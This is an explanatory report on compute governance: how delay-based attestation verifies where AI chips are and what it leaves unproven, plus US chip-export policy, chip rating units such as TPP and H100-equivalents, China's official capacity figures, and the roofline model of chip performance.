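# From verified AI chips to computing capacity and compute actually used

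## What does a verified chip location establish, and what does it leave out?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic used in training and running AI models. The best-known examples are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another family. Training produces a model by having computers work through large amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, so the same unit can measure both. That unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. Total FLOP measures how much work a computer has done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast it works. A chip that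 ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an hour would do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but it would do none if it were switched off.

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to advanced AI. Unlike data or ideas, it comes from countable physical objects, which makes chips an attractive point of control for governments. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the diversion of chips to unauthorized countries as beyond dispute, though nobody knows its exact volume. Other proposals go beyond export controls to agreements between states or companies that would limit AI development itself.

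Either kind of rule needs a way to check compliance. Verification researchers call the party being checked the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Under US export controls, the verifier is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the prover is the company that exported the chips or now holds them. Under an AI agreement, the prover might be a country.

### How a delay-based location check works

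Inspectors can check where chips are by reading serial numbers, but a serial number can be attached to a replica that doesn't work. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers only as a first screen and confirm them with attestation from a chip that is switched on.

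Attestation is a statement signed with a cryptographic key held in the chip, which lets a remote party check the chip's identity or the state of its software. The key has two halves. The secret half stays inside the chip and produces signatures; the public half lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. A delay-based (or "ping-based") location check combines such a signature with a stopwatch:

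1. The manufacturer places a unique secret key in each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key. A registry links that key to an owner and an approved site.
2. A landmark server, meaning a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
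4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number was fresh, nobody can have recorded or prepared the reply beforehand.
5. The verifier converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.
6. Other landmarks do the same from other places. The chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

The conversion in step 5 rests on the fact that no signal outruns light. If the round trip took time *t* and the signal travelled at speed *v*, the distance *d* between landmark and chip obeys

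*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

with the division by two because the signal goes out and comes back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 km away, or 400 km if the verifier is sure that the signal went through ordinary fibre the whole way. The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and no reply from there could arrive in under about 13 milliseconds. So the verifier can rule out China without knowing which building the chip is in.

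The round-trip time *t* gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Congested networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to compute its signature all lengthen *t*, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the circle's radius at the vacuum speed of light. A verifier can subtract the signing time, but only with good evidence that the chip cannot sign any faster. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is close, but a slow one proves very little, since the chip could be in Shenzhen or next door on a bad connection.

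The check can narrow a chip's location to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays from Tech Times. At the vacuum speed of light, a signal travels 20 miles and back in roughly a fifth of a millisecond, which leaves almost no room for delay. Even at that precision, the check cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. A site in Singapore and one across the strait in Malaysia can be less than 20 miles apart, so the method distinguishes distant countries better than adjacent ones.

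Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to cheat. A smuggler can route traffic indirectly to make a chip's position less certain, or use dark fibre (cable that lies unused until someone leases it) and other fast links to make a chip seem to be somewhere it is not. An adversary can also take over a landmark server and falsify the timings. Faster links can fool a verifier who assumes typical internet speeds, but not one who calculates with the speed of light and accepts the larger circle that results. A compromised landmark is worse, because the formula then uses a false *t*. A stolen key is also worse than a fast link, because someone who copied the secret half out of a chip could load it into a cheap device at the approved site and ship the chip anywhere.

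These limits don't make the method impractical. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary but successful prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip. They estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also point out that a chip in a shipping container or warehouse has no power or network connection, so the method can't reveal a diversion until somebody installs the chip or fails to install it when expected.

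CSET compared location methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favoured a centralized ping-based system with physical inspections to follow up its leads. It recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET says location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that they also have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

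### What a pass proves

A pass supports one sentence: this key answered from within this region at this time.

A verified location establishes more than a sticker or a customs form can, and for some purposes it is enough. But it establishes only where a key is, and any claim about the chip holding that key needs further evidence. For example, the key carries no information about the chip's performance unless the manufacturer's records tie it to a particular product. With those records, the verifier can look up what the chip should be capable of and begin to compare it with other models on a common scale, such as total processing performance (the US export-control rating) or H100-equivalents.

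It is harder to establish that the chip works properly. A valid reply shows that it has power, a network connection and a functioning security circuit. The check would have exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case at once, since a dummy server has no key to sign with. But a valid reply does not show that the arithmetic units and the memory, which do the useful work, are in good condition, so a real chip with faulty memory might pass every time.

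A verified location also doesn't show how much a chip was used, because signing one short number takes a negligible share of the chip's time. If a landmark sent a challenge every hour for 30 days, a chip that spent the month training a model and a chip that sat idle between challenges would both leave a record of 720 valid replies. If the challenges came monthly, the record would provide little evidence even of where the chip was between them.

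A passed location check reveals even less about the workload, because the signature covers the challenge and not the job the chip is running. It also doesn't identify the user. Voltgrid News notes that this matters for rented chips, since a customer in one country can use a data centre in another over the internet without moving any hardware. Every chip can still be where its licence says it should be. The Commerce Department evidently shares the concern. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), it announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, arguing that foreign data centres could otherwise give customers remote use of chips that export controls forbid shipping to them.

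### Location checks in US policy

The main bill on these checks is the Chip Security Act. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025 in response to reports of chip smuggling into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

The committee's text is looser than the phrase "location verification" suggests. The bill, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose either periodic on-site audits or ping-based checks. Rehman objects that "periodic" need not mean unannounced, so an owner with something to hide could remove it before the auditors came. The objection seems right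 about inspections, and it favors ping-based checks, which can run at any hour without notice.

Whether industry can deliver that option has been disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, but the prototype on the H100 and Nvidia's own product make Foster's version more believable. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027, under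 which an advanced GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect at all.

The Chip Security Act's immediate prospects depend on the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for over half a century. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export-control measures to it. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on 4 December that congressional leaders might release the text within days. The main bill in the package is the AI Overwatch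 Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In November, Newsroom America listed the Chip Security Act among the three candidates, so it is probably in the package too, but this can't be confirmed until the text is published.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced on its own initiative that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia said it covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool judges location from communication delay and telemetry, the operating data that servers report about themselves, including some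 on how the chips are running.

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, no list of covered models and no consequence for a provider that declines. The announcement also gave no total for chips in the field, so nobody can calculate what share the 100,000 represents. Tech Times reports that the attestation the tool relies on works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which would leave out the older H100s that many providers still rent.

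### From where a chip is to what it did

All of these measures check whether a chip is where its licence allows it to be. A regulator who collects enough of these yes-or-no answers has done most of what a location rule demands. An agreement to limit AI development instead requires knowing how much compute a party has and how that party used it.

A company can break an export rule without breaking an AI agreement, or the reverse. A company that moves a thousand chips from a licensed site to an unlicensed one has broken an export rule, but if it tells the verifier about the move, it may have done nothing that an AI agreement forbids. A company whose chips never leave their declared building can pass every location check while it trains a model far larger than the agreement permits. Ten thousand passes show that a party holds at least ten thousand chips, but it may hold more, because unregistered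 chips never receive a challenge. To verify that a party is under a compute cap, the verifier also needs an upper limit on the party's chips, which passes alone don't provide.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls are a good place to test mechanisms that could later serve international AI agreements. This is true of the parts that would carry over, such as keys, registries and landmark networks. Judging by their own ratings, though, much work would remain. They rate delay-based location checks as highly effective, but give lower ratings to their two methods for checking what chips are used for: low for comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, and medium for auditing how much capacity a cloud provider has supplied to each customer.

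To get from the first question to the second, a verifier has to work out a series of quantities, each of which requires information that the previous one does not contain. The table shows these quantities over 30 days for an imaginary party with 10,000 identical chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A chip-hour here means one chip active for one hour, and a declared workload is a computing job that the prover has reported to the verifier.

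| Quantity | What the verifier must learn | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified chips | Which keys answered from the declared sites | 10,000 chips |
| Weighted capacity | How fast each model of chip is, on a common scale | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Active chip-hours | How long the chips were running (here 60% of the time) | 4.32 million of a possible 7.2 million |
| Operations performed | What share of peak speed they reached while running (here 40%) | about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
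| Operations explained by declared workloads | How much arithmetic the reported jobs needed | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A verifier who has only the first row knows nothing about the last two. If the verifier also knows the chips' speed, it can work out only that the month's work was between zero, if the chips sat idle, and about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if all of them ran at peak speed without a break. The location record would be the same in both cases.

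The lower rows narrow the range but introduce their own errors. In the example, the declared jobs leave about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained, a fifth of the estimated total. That gap could be a hidden training run, or it could equally come from a bad estimate in the row above. If the chips reached 32% of their peak speed rather than 40%, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and there would be no gap.

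## How are different chips put on one scale?

Counting verified chips gives a misleading total when the chips differ in speed. At the end of 2025, an Amazon data-centre campus in Indiana held roughly 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, counts them as equivalent to about 470,000 Nvidia H100s. A verifier with the manufacturer's records can also put different chips on one scale by multiplying the number of each type of chip by its speed and adding up the results.

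Chips are hard to put on one scale because each has several speeds, depending on how many bits it uses to store each number. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits per number. AI models can use much less precise arithmetic, so AI chips also work with 16-bit, 8-bit and, more recently, 4-bit numbers. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 TFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers.

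If the imaginary party's 10,000 chips were H100s, its ceiling of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month would apply only to 16-bit work. For 8-bit work, the ceiling would be about 5.1 × 10²⁵. A verifier who doesn't ask about the number format can therefore be wrong about capacity by a factor of two before seeing any record of use.

### The export-control rating

US export law deals with the problem by multiplying speed by bit length. BIS had first restricted AI chips in October 2022. A year later, BIS (2023) rewrote the main entry for them, numbered 3A090, partly to simplify the calculations it demanded. The technical notes to that entry define total processing performance as

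TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is this operation, because each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights and keeps a running total.

The factor of 2 in the TPP formula is there because chip makers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The datasheet figure in TFLOP/s (or TOPS, the equivalent for whole numbers) already includes the 2, so TPP is that figure times the bit length, with no need to work out MacTOPS separately. CSET calculates TPP this way in its analysis of more than 900 AI chip products.

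The notes also settle several choices that could otherwise change the answer.

The bit length in TPP is the length of the longer number being multiplied. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input, the bit length is 16. Chips usually keep the running total in a longer format, often 32 bits, to stop rounding errors from building up, but the length of the total doesn't affect TPP.

The speed must be the dense rate. Some chips can skip part of the work when a model's weights contain zeros in a regular pattern, and their makers advertise a "sparse" rate that assumes such a pattern. The sparse rate is typically double the dense one. AMD, for example, lists the MI300X at 1,307 TFLOP/s dense and 2,615 sparse at 16 bits. Using the larger number would double the chip's calculated TPP.

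A chip that supports several formats is rated by the format that gives it the highest TPP, so an exporter cannot lower the rating by quoting a format in which the chip is slow.

If a chip contains several processing units, its TPP is the sum of their TPPs. A package with a graphics processor rated at 15,000 and a general-purpose processor rated at 2,000 has a TPP of 17,000.

Finally, the speed used in TPP is the chip's theoretical maximum. CSET points out that reaching it would require ideal cooling, data that is always available and operations that never wait for one another, so real performance will usually be lower. TPP also does not account for memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the arithmetic circuits.

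### Why the H100 gets the same rating twice

The H100 shows how the formula works. The last column is the datasheet rate times the bit length.

| Format | Peak rate (TFLOP/s) | Bit length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary arithmetic | 67 | 32 | about 2,100 |
| 16-bit, dense | 990 | 16 | 15,840 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit, sparse (not allowed) | 3,958 | 8 | 31,664 |

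The two middle rows agree, apart from rounding, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the chip's speed. A data path that carries one 16-bit number can carry two 8-bit numbers in the same time, and designers have tended to build their arithmetic units to match. Each multiplication has two inputs, so if both have the same length, TPP (2 × MacTOPS × bit length) is exactly the number of input bits the chip can multiply per second, in trillions.

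The product of speed and bit length is not always constant, though. In the first row, it is only about a seventh of the H100's rating, because the chip does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on separate, much smaller circuits. The product can also rise in shorter formats. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so shorter formats save more space on multipliers than on wiring. A designer who wants to favour 4-bit arithmetic can use that space to make the 4-bit rate more than double the 8-bit rate. Nvidia did this with Blackwell Ultra, the later version of its Blackwell generation, which reaches 5,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 15,000 at 4 bits. The products are 40,000 and 60,000, and TPP is based on the highest, so the chip's TPP is 60,000.

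The formula also needs an operations rate, which makers of general-purpose server processors (CPUs) rarely publish, although some of these processors now contain units for AI arithmetic. CSET estimates the rate by multiplying the operations per core in each clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. But a processor has a base clock and a faster boost clock, and when CSET wrote, BIS had not said which to use. A hypothetical processor with 64 cores that each do 2,000 8-bit operations per cycle would have a TPP of 2,048 at 2 GHz and 3,072 at 3 GHz.

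CSET found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to cross one of the thresholds for China, which BIS probably did not intend. A verifier whose registry covered only GPUs and TPUs would miss such processors, though each adds little computing capacity.

### Two meanings of "H100-equivalent"

Few people have an intuition for 15,840 TPP, so analysts often express capacity as an equivalent number of H100s. This unit, written H100e, has more than one definition.

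Epoch AI compares chips by their peak 8-bit rate. An H100, at 1,979 TFLOP/s, counts as 1 H100-equivalent (H100e). A Trainium2, at 1,299 TFLOP/s, counts as 0.66 H100e, so 700,000 of them count as fewer than 500,000 H100e. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200, a first-version Blackwell product, counts as 2.53 H100e.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, uses a different definition in its draft treaty. *Article II* sets one H100-equivalent (H100e) at 990 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, "or" a TPP of 15,840. These are equivalent for the H100, but Blackwell Ultra counts as 2.5 H100e by its 16-bit rate and 3.8 by its TPP. The draft later measures clusters by adding up the TPP of their chips, so TPP is presumably meant to take precedence, but the treaty should probably state this explicitly.

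The draft's example cluster of 16 H100s has a combined speed of 16 × 990 = 15,840 TFLOP/s. This is easy to confuse with the TPP of a single H100, which is also 15,840 because the bit length happens to equal the number of chips. The cluster's TPP is 253,440.

Comparing capacity with work done raises a more serious difficulty. The draft counts the operations in a training run either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the total in whatever format the run used, whichever is higher. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at full speed therefore accumulates 1,979 trillion countable operations per second, although the treaty's unit rates it at 990 trillion. If a verifier calculates the most work a site could have done in a month by multiplying its H100e by 990 TFLOP/s and by the length of the month, an honest operator who trained in 8-bit arithmetic could declare up to twice that amount. The mismatch is larger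 for Blackwell Ultra. Its TPP corresponds to 3,750 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, but it could perform four times as many countable operations at 4 bits.

To fix the mismatch, the verifier can calculate the ceiling from the fastest format each chip supports, or the treaty can weight operations by bit length in the same way as capacity, so an 8-bit operation would count as half a 16-bit one. Either works as long as capacity and use have the same unit.

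### Units for buying and selling compute

Markets also need a standard unit, because a buyer who can rent either of two chips wants to know which is cheaper for its work. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports at least five different public uses of the abbreviation SCU, for "standard" or "standardized" compute unit. Li, Liu and colleagues work for KunlunMeta, a Shanghai company that promotes its own unit.

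One of these, the SCU, came from the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data, which announced plans for compute futures in May 2026. As Li and colleagues describe the plan, one SCU was one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for an hour, and fixed coefficients would convert other chips. An SCU is a quantity of work, unlike H100e. At peak speed, it equals 990 × 10¹² operations per second for 3,600 seconds, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

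The contracts that followed have no such unit. CME Group's August notice, *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), sets out one contract based on rental prices for H100s and another for B200s, a Blackwell chip. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month (365 ÷ 12 × 24). The contracts are priced in dollars per GPU-hour and settle in cash. CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review.

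The notice mentions no number format and gives no conversion rate between an H100-hour and a B200-hour. Each chip has its own contract, so no rate is needed, and the chips' relative price can change, which a fixed rate would not allow. These are rented hours, which matters to a verifier because a GPU-hour counts whether the customer trains a model or leaves the chip idle.

Other units convert between chips in different ways. The Chinese company DataCanvas sells "one degree of compute", or DCU, which is 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits for an hour. That rate is the peak speed of the A100, the H100's predecessor, and an hour on an H100 comes to about 3.2 DCU. China Telecom's cloud business has described a unit that multiplies a chip's 16-bit speed by its bandwidth. Another proposal defines a unit as 20 kWh of certified computing, regardless of the chip's speed.

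The most instructive of the alternatives is a unit that Kohlenberg proposed in May 2026 for a compute clearing house. It tries to describe a machine more fully than a peak rate can, by combining four quantities with fixed weights. Li and colleagues give the sum for an H100:

| Quantity | Weight | H100 value | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 0.50 | 989 TFLOP/s | 494.5 | 41% |
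| 64-bit processor arithmetic | 0.10 | 120 | 12 | 1% |
| Memory | 0.20 | 80 GB | 16 | 1% |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.20 | 3,350 GB/s | 670 | 56% |

The total is 1,192.5, which the proposal sets equal to one unit. Arithmetic has the largest weight and bandwidth a much smaller one, but bandwidth supplies over half the score because its value in gigabytes per second is a large number. In terabytes per second it would be 3.35, and its share would fall to about 0.1%. So a supplier could change the relative value of two chips by changing the units of measurement. Dividing each quantity by the H100's value first would fix this, but the problem shows why a verifier might prefer a cruder scale that is harder to distort.

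Units tied to a product also become outdated. Amazon's early cloud unit, the ECU, represented a processor from 2006 or 2007 running at 1.0 to 1.2 GHz, and Amazon later moved away from it as hardware changed. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by stating the H100's speed as well as its name, so people could apply the definition in 2040 without a working H100.

### China's official totals

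The same question about number format applies to the largest published totals of AI computing capacity. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the official figure for the end of June but does not give a number format. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and "intelligent" computing is the official term for the kind used for AI.

There is evidence for two different scales. According to Li and colleagues, the national method of the industry ministry (MIIT) converts all processors to their theoretical peak performance at 32-bit precision. Operators report every quarter, and inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms. The ministry's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) adds general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity into one total without naming a number format.

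Its glossary, however, equates 1 EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, which suggests that the unit refers to 32-bit arithmetic. Tianhe-2A has a theoretical peak of about 0.1 EFLOPS at 64 bits, so five of them reach only half an EFLOPS at 64 bits but about one at 32 bits. That fits what Li and colleagues report.

Shenzhen's plan for 2025, as cnstock reproduces it, instead set a separate target for each type of computing: 14 EFLOPS of general computing at 32 bits, 25 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at 16 bits and 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing at 64 bits. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *City sets target to take lead in computing power* (2023) summarizes the same plan in English. Adding the three numbers directly gives 41 EFLOPS. Converting them all to 32 bits first, assuming that doubling the number of bits halves the speed, gives 14 + 12.5 + 4 = 30.5 EFLOPS.

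The number of H100s equivalent to 2,185 EFLOPS depends on the numerical precision behind the figure. If the figure refers to 16-bit peaks, it equals about 2.2 million H100s. If the ministry halves 16-bit rates to get a 32-bit equivalent, it equals 4.4 million. If the ministry uses the ordinary 32-bit rates on datasheets, where an H100 reaches only 67 TFLOP/s, it equals about 33 million.

The last reading is hard to believe. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold a little over 13 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Some chips are relatively better at 32-bit arithmetic than the H100, which would bring the number down, but probably not by enough.

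The growth of the figure also suggests that the counting convention may have changed. The 2023 plan aimed for a national total of 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35% of it, or 105 EFLOPS, intelligent. The figure for June 2026 is about 21 times as large. China has built a great deal since then, but a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit counting would explain part of the increase. The current figure seems most likely to be 16-bit, but anyone relying on it in an agreement would want the ministry to confirm that.

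### One fleet under several conventions

The table compares the conventions for a hypothetical party that holds 1,000 each of four chips: Nvidia's H100, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, Google's Ironwood (its seventh-generation TPU) and Huawei's Ascend 910B. The rates are dense peaks for one chip, and the last three columns give the H100e of all 1,000 chips of each model, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Chip | TFLOP/s at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | TPP of one chip | H100e by 16-bit rate | H100e by 8-bit rate | H100e by TPP |
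|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 / 1,979 / none | 15,840 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2,500 / 5,000 / 15,000 | 60,000 | 2,530 | 2,530 | 3,790 |
| Ironwood | 2,307 / 4,614 / none | 36,912 | 2,330 | 2,330 | 2,330 |
| Ascend 910B | 400 / 800 / none | 6,400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Fleet of 4,000 | | | 6,260 | 6,260 | 7,520 |

The Ascend figures have the weakest support. Li and colleagues note that Huawei has never published specifications for the chip itself, and they cite an outside estimate of about 400 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure in the table is assumed to be double the 16-bit one. To check these figures, a verifier would have to get the specifications from Huawei or test a sample.

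The 16-bit and 8-bit conventions give the same total because all four chips double their speed from one format to the other. The total by TPP is 20% higher, entirely because of Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit rate. This gap depends on the mix of chips, ranging from zero in a fleet without Blackwell Ultra to 50% in a fleet of only Blackwell Ultra. As newer chips replace older ones, conventions that once gave the same total can start to give different totals, even if their definitions don't change.

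If each chip were rated by its fastest format, regardless of bit length, the fleet would come to about 11,300 H100e, 80% more than by the 8-bit rate, because Blackwell Ultra's 15,000 TFLOP/s is 7.6 times the H100's best rate. If chips were rated by their ordinary 32-bit peaks instead, Blackwell Ultra would count as barely 1.2 H100s, because it reaches only about 80 TFLOP/s in that format.

The right number depends on the job. Blackwell Ultra is worth about two and a half H100s for a job that needs 16-bit precision, and TPP overstates it by half. If the job runs well at 4 bits, the chip could do the work of seven or eight H100s, and even TPP understates it. A verifier rarely knows the job in advance, so TPP is a reasonable compromise for a limit on capacity. It gives some credit for short formats without counting a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one.

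To guard against a poor choice of scale, an agreement can require the prover to declare how many chips of each model it has, along with each model's dense rate in every format. The verifier can then recalculate the total under any convention, including one the parties adopt later. The verifier can't recover the chip counts from a total of "7,520 H100e" alone, because many different fleets would produce it.

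### Adding up TPP in US export law

US regulators already add up TPP across chips, most clearly in a licence exception for small shipments. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* lets a buyer in an eligible country receive advanced chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year. That is about 1,700 H100s, at 15,840 each, or about 450 Blackwell Ultras. On the 8-bit scale, 450 Blackwell Ultras equal only about 1,130 H100s, so the TPP limit gives a buyer who prefers the newer chip and has no use for 4-bit arithmetic a third less capacity.

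The rule counts shipments from all exporters together, so a buyer cannot get a new allowance by using a second supplier. It defines the recipient as the ultimate parent company, which prevents a group from claiming one allowance for each subsidiary. The buyer must certify that it has not already reached the limit and must tell BIS when it does. Exporters must notify BIS before any shipment with a combined TPP of 3.2 million, or about 200 H100s.

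The exception was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework required licences for advanced chips worldwide and based licensing decisions partly on the amount of computing power involved. Most countries outside a group of close allies were each to be allocated 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told enforcement officials not to apply it.

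The policy has ended, but its wording remains in the regulations. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations checked in late August 2026, still instructs applicants to calculate TPP country by country where an allocation applies. The fact that the same regulations contain the 26.9 million exception is therefore weak evidence that exporters can use it in practice.

The same supplement also requires anyone applying for a licence to export AI chips to state the total TPP of each item, found by adding up the TPP of every chip. The applicant must also attach a purchase order, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on it. The government therefore has an upper limit, in a common unit, on how much capacity each licence can add for a buyer.

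Sales to China have a different kind of volume limit. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences case by case for chips up to roughly the class of Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. For each product, a maker could ship to China at most half the volume it had shipped to customers in the United States. Because the rule compares each product only with itself, officials get the same result whether they count chips or TPP. Converting chips to TPP matters only when a limit covers several products together.

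All of these totals measure deliveries, and an annual limit on deliveries only loosely limits what a buyer owns. A company that used the full 26.9 million TPP exception every year for five years would have received 134.5 million TPP, or about 8,500 H100s, without exceeding the limit. The regulation doesn't add the years together or subtract chips that have failed or moved elsewhere.

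## Why do equally rated chips do different amounts of work?

TPP and H100-equivalents rate a chip by how fast its arithmetic circuits run when data always reaches them in time, but data often arrives late. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same peak arithmetic rate and so the same TPP, but in one public benchmark the H200 generated roughly twice as much text. Nvidia's H20, designed to stay within US export limits, has 15% of the H100's TPP but can in principle generate text faster than an H100 for a single user.

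### The roofline model

A model's weights sit in memory beside the processor. The chip has to move them to its arithmetic circuits before it can use them, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it can do so. Engineers compare the two speeds with the roofline model. Its main quantity is arithmetic intensity, which *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) defines as the number of operations a job performs for each byte it loads from memory. Then

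attainable rate = the lesser of *P* and *B* × *I*

where *P* is the chip's peak rate, *B* its memory bandwidth and *I* the job's arithmetic intensity. On a graph, the attainable rate rises with intensity until it reaches *P* and then stays flat, like a sloping roof that meets a level one. The corner, or ridge point, lies at *I* = *P* / *B*. For example, a processor with a peak of 1 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 50 GB/s has its ridge point at 20 FLOP per byte. A job that does only 5 FLOP per byte can't run faster than 0.25 TFLOP/s on it, a quarter of the peak.

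Language models do work both above and below the ridge point. During prefill, when a model processes a prompt, the chip handles many tokens (words or pieces of words) together and uses each weight it fetches for all of them. Training reuses weights in the same way. During decode, when the model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that decode for one user takes roughly one or two operations per byte, far below the ridge point of any current AI chip.

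A workload can use most of a chip's arithmetic capacity but little of its memory bandwidth. In measurements from *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), an A100, an older chip, exceeded 70% of its peak arithmetic rate while reading prompts of about 4,000 tokens, but left about 97% of its memory bandwidth unused.

### The H20 against the H100

The H20 is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but has slightly faster memory. The upper part of this table gives datasheet figures from *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026). The lower part applies the roofline formula to a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, leaving out smaller terms.

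| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate at 8 bits | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 296 TFLOP/s |
| TPP | about 15,840 | about 2,370 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ridge point | about 590 FLOP/byte | about 74 FLOP/byte |
| Shortest time to read an 8,000-token prompt | 0.57 s | 3.8 s |
| Shortest time to write one token for one user | 21 ms | 17.5 ms |

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token needs 140 billion operations and a prompt of 8,000 tokens needs 1.12 × 10¹⁵. The chip reuses each weight thousands of times, which puts the job far above both ridge points, so the time is the number of operations divided by the peak rate. The H100 finishes 6.7 times sooner, which matches the ratio of the two chips' TPP.

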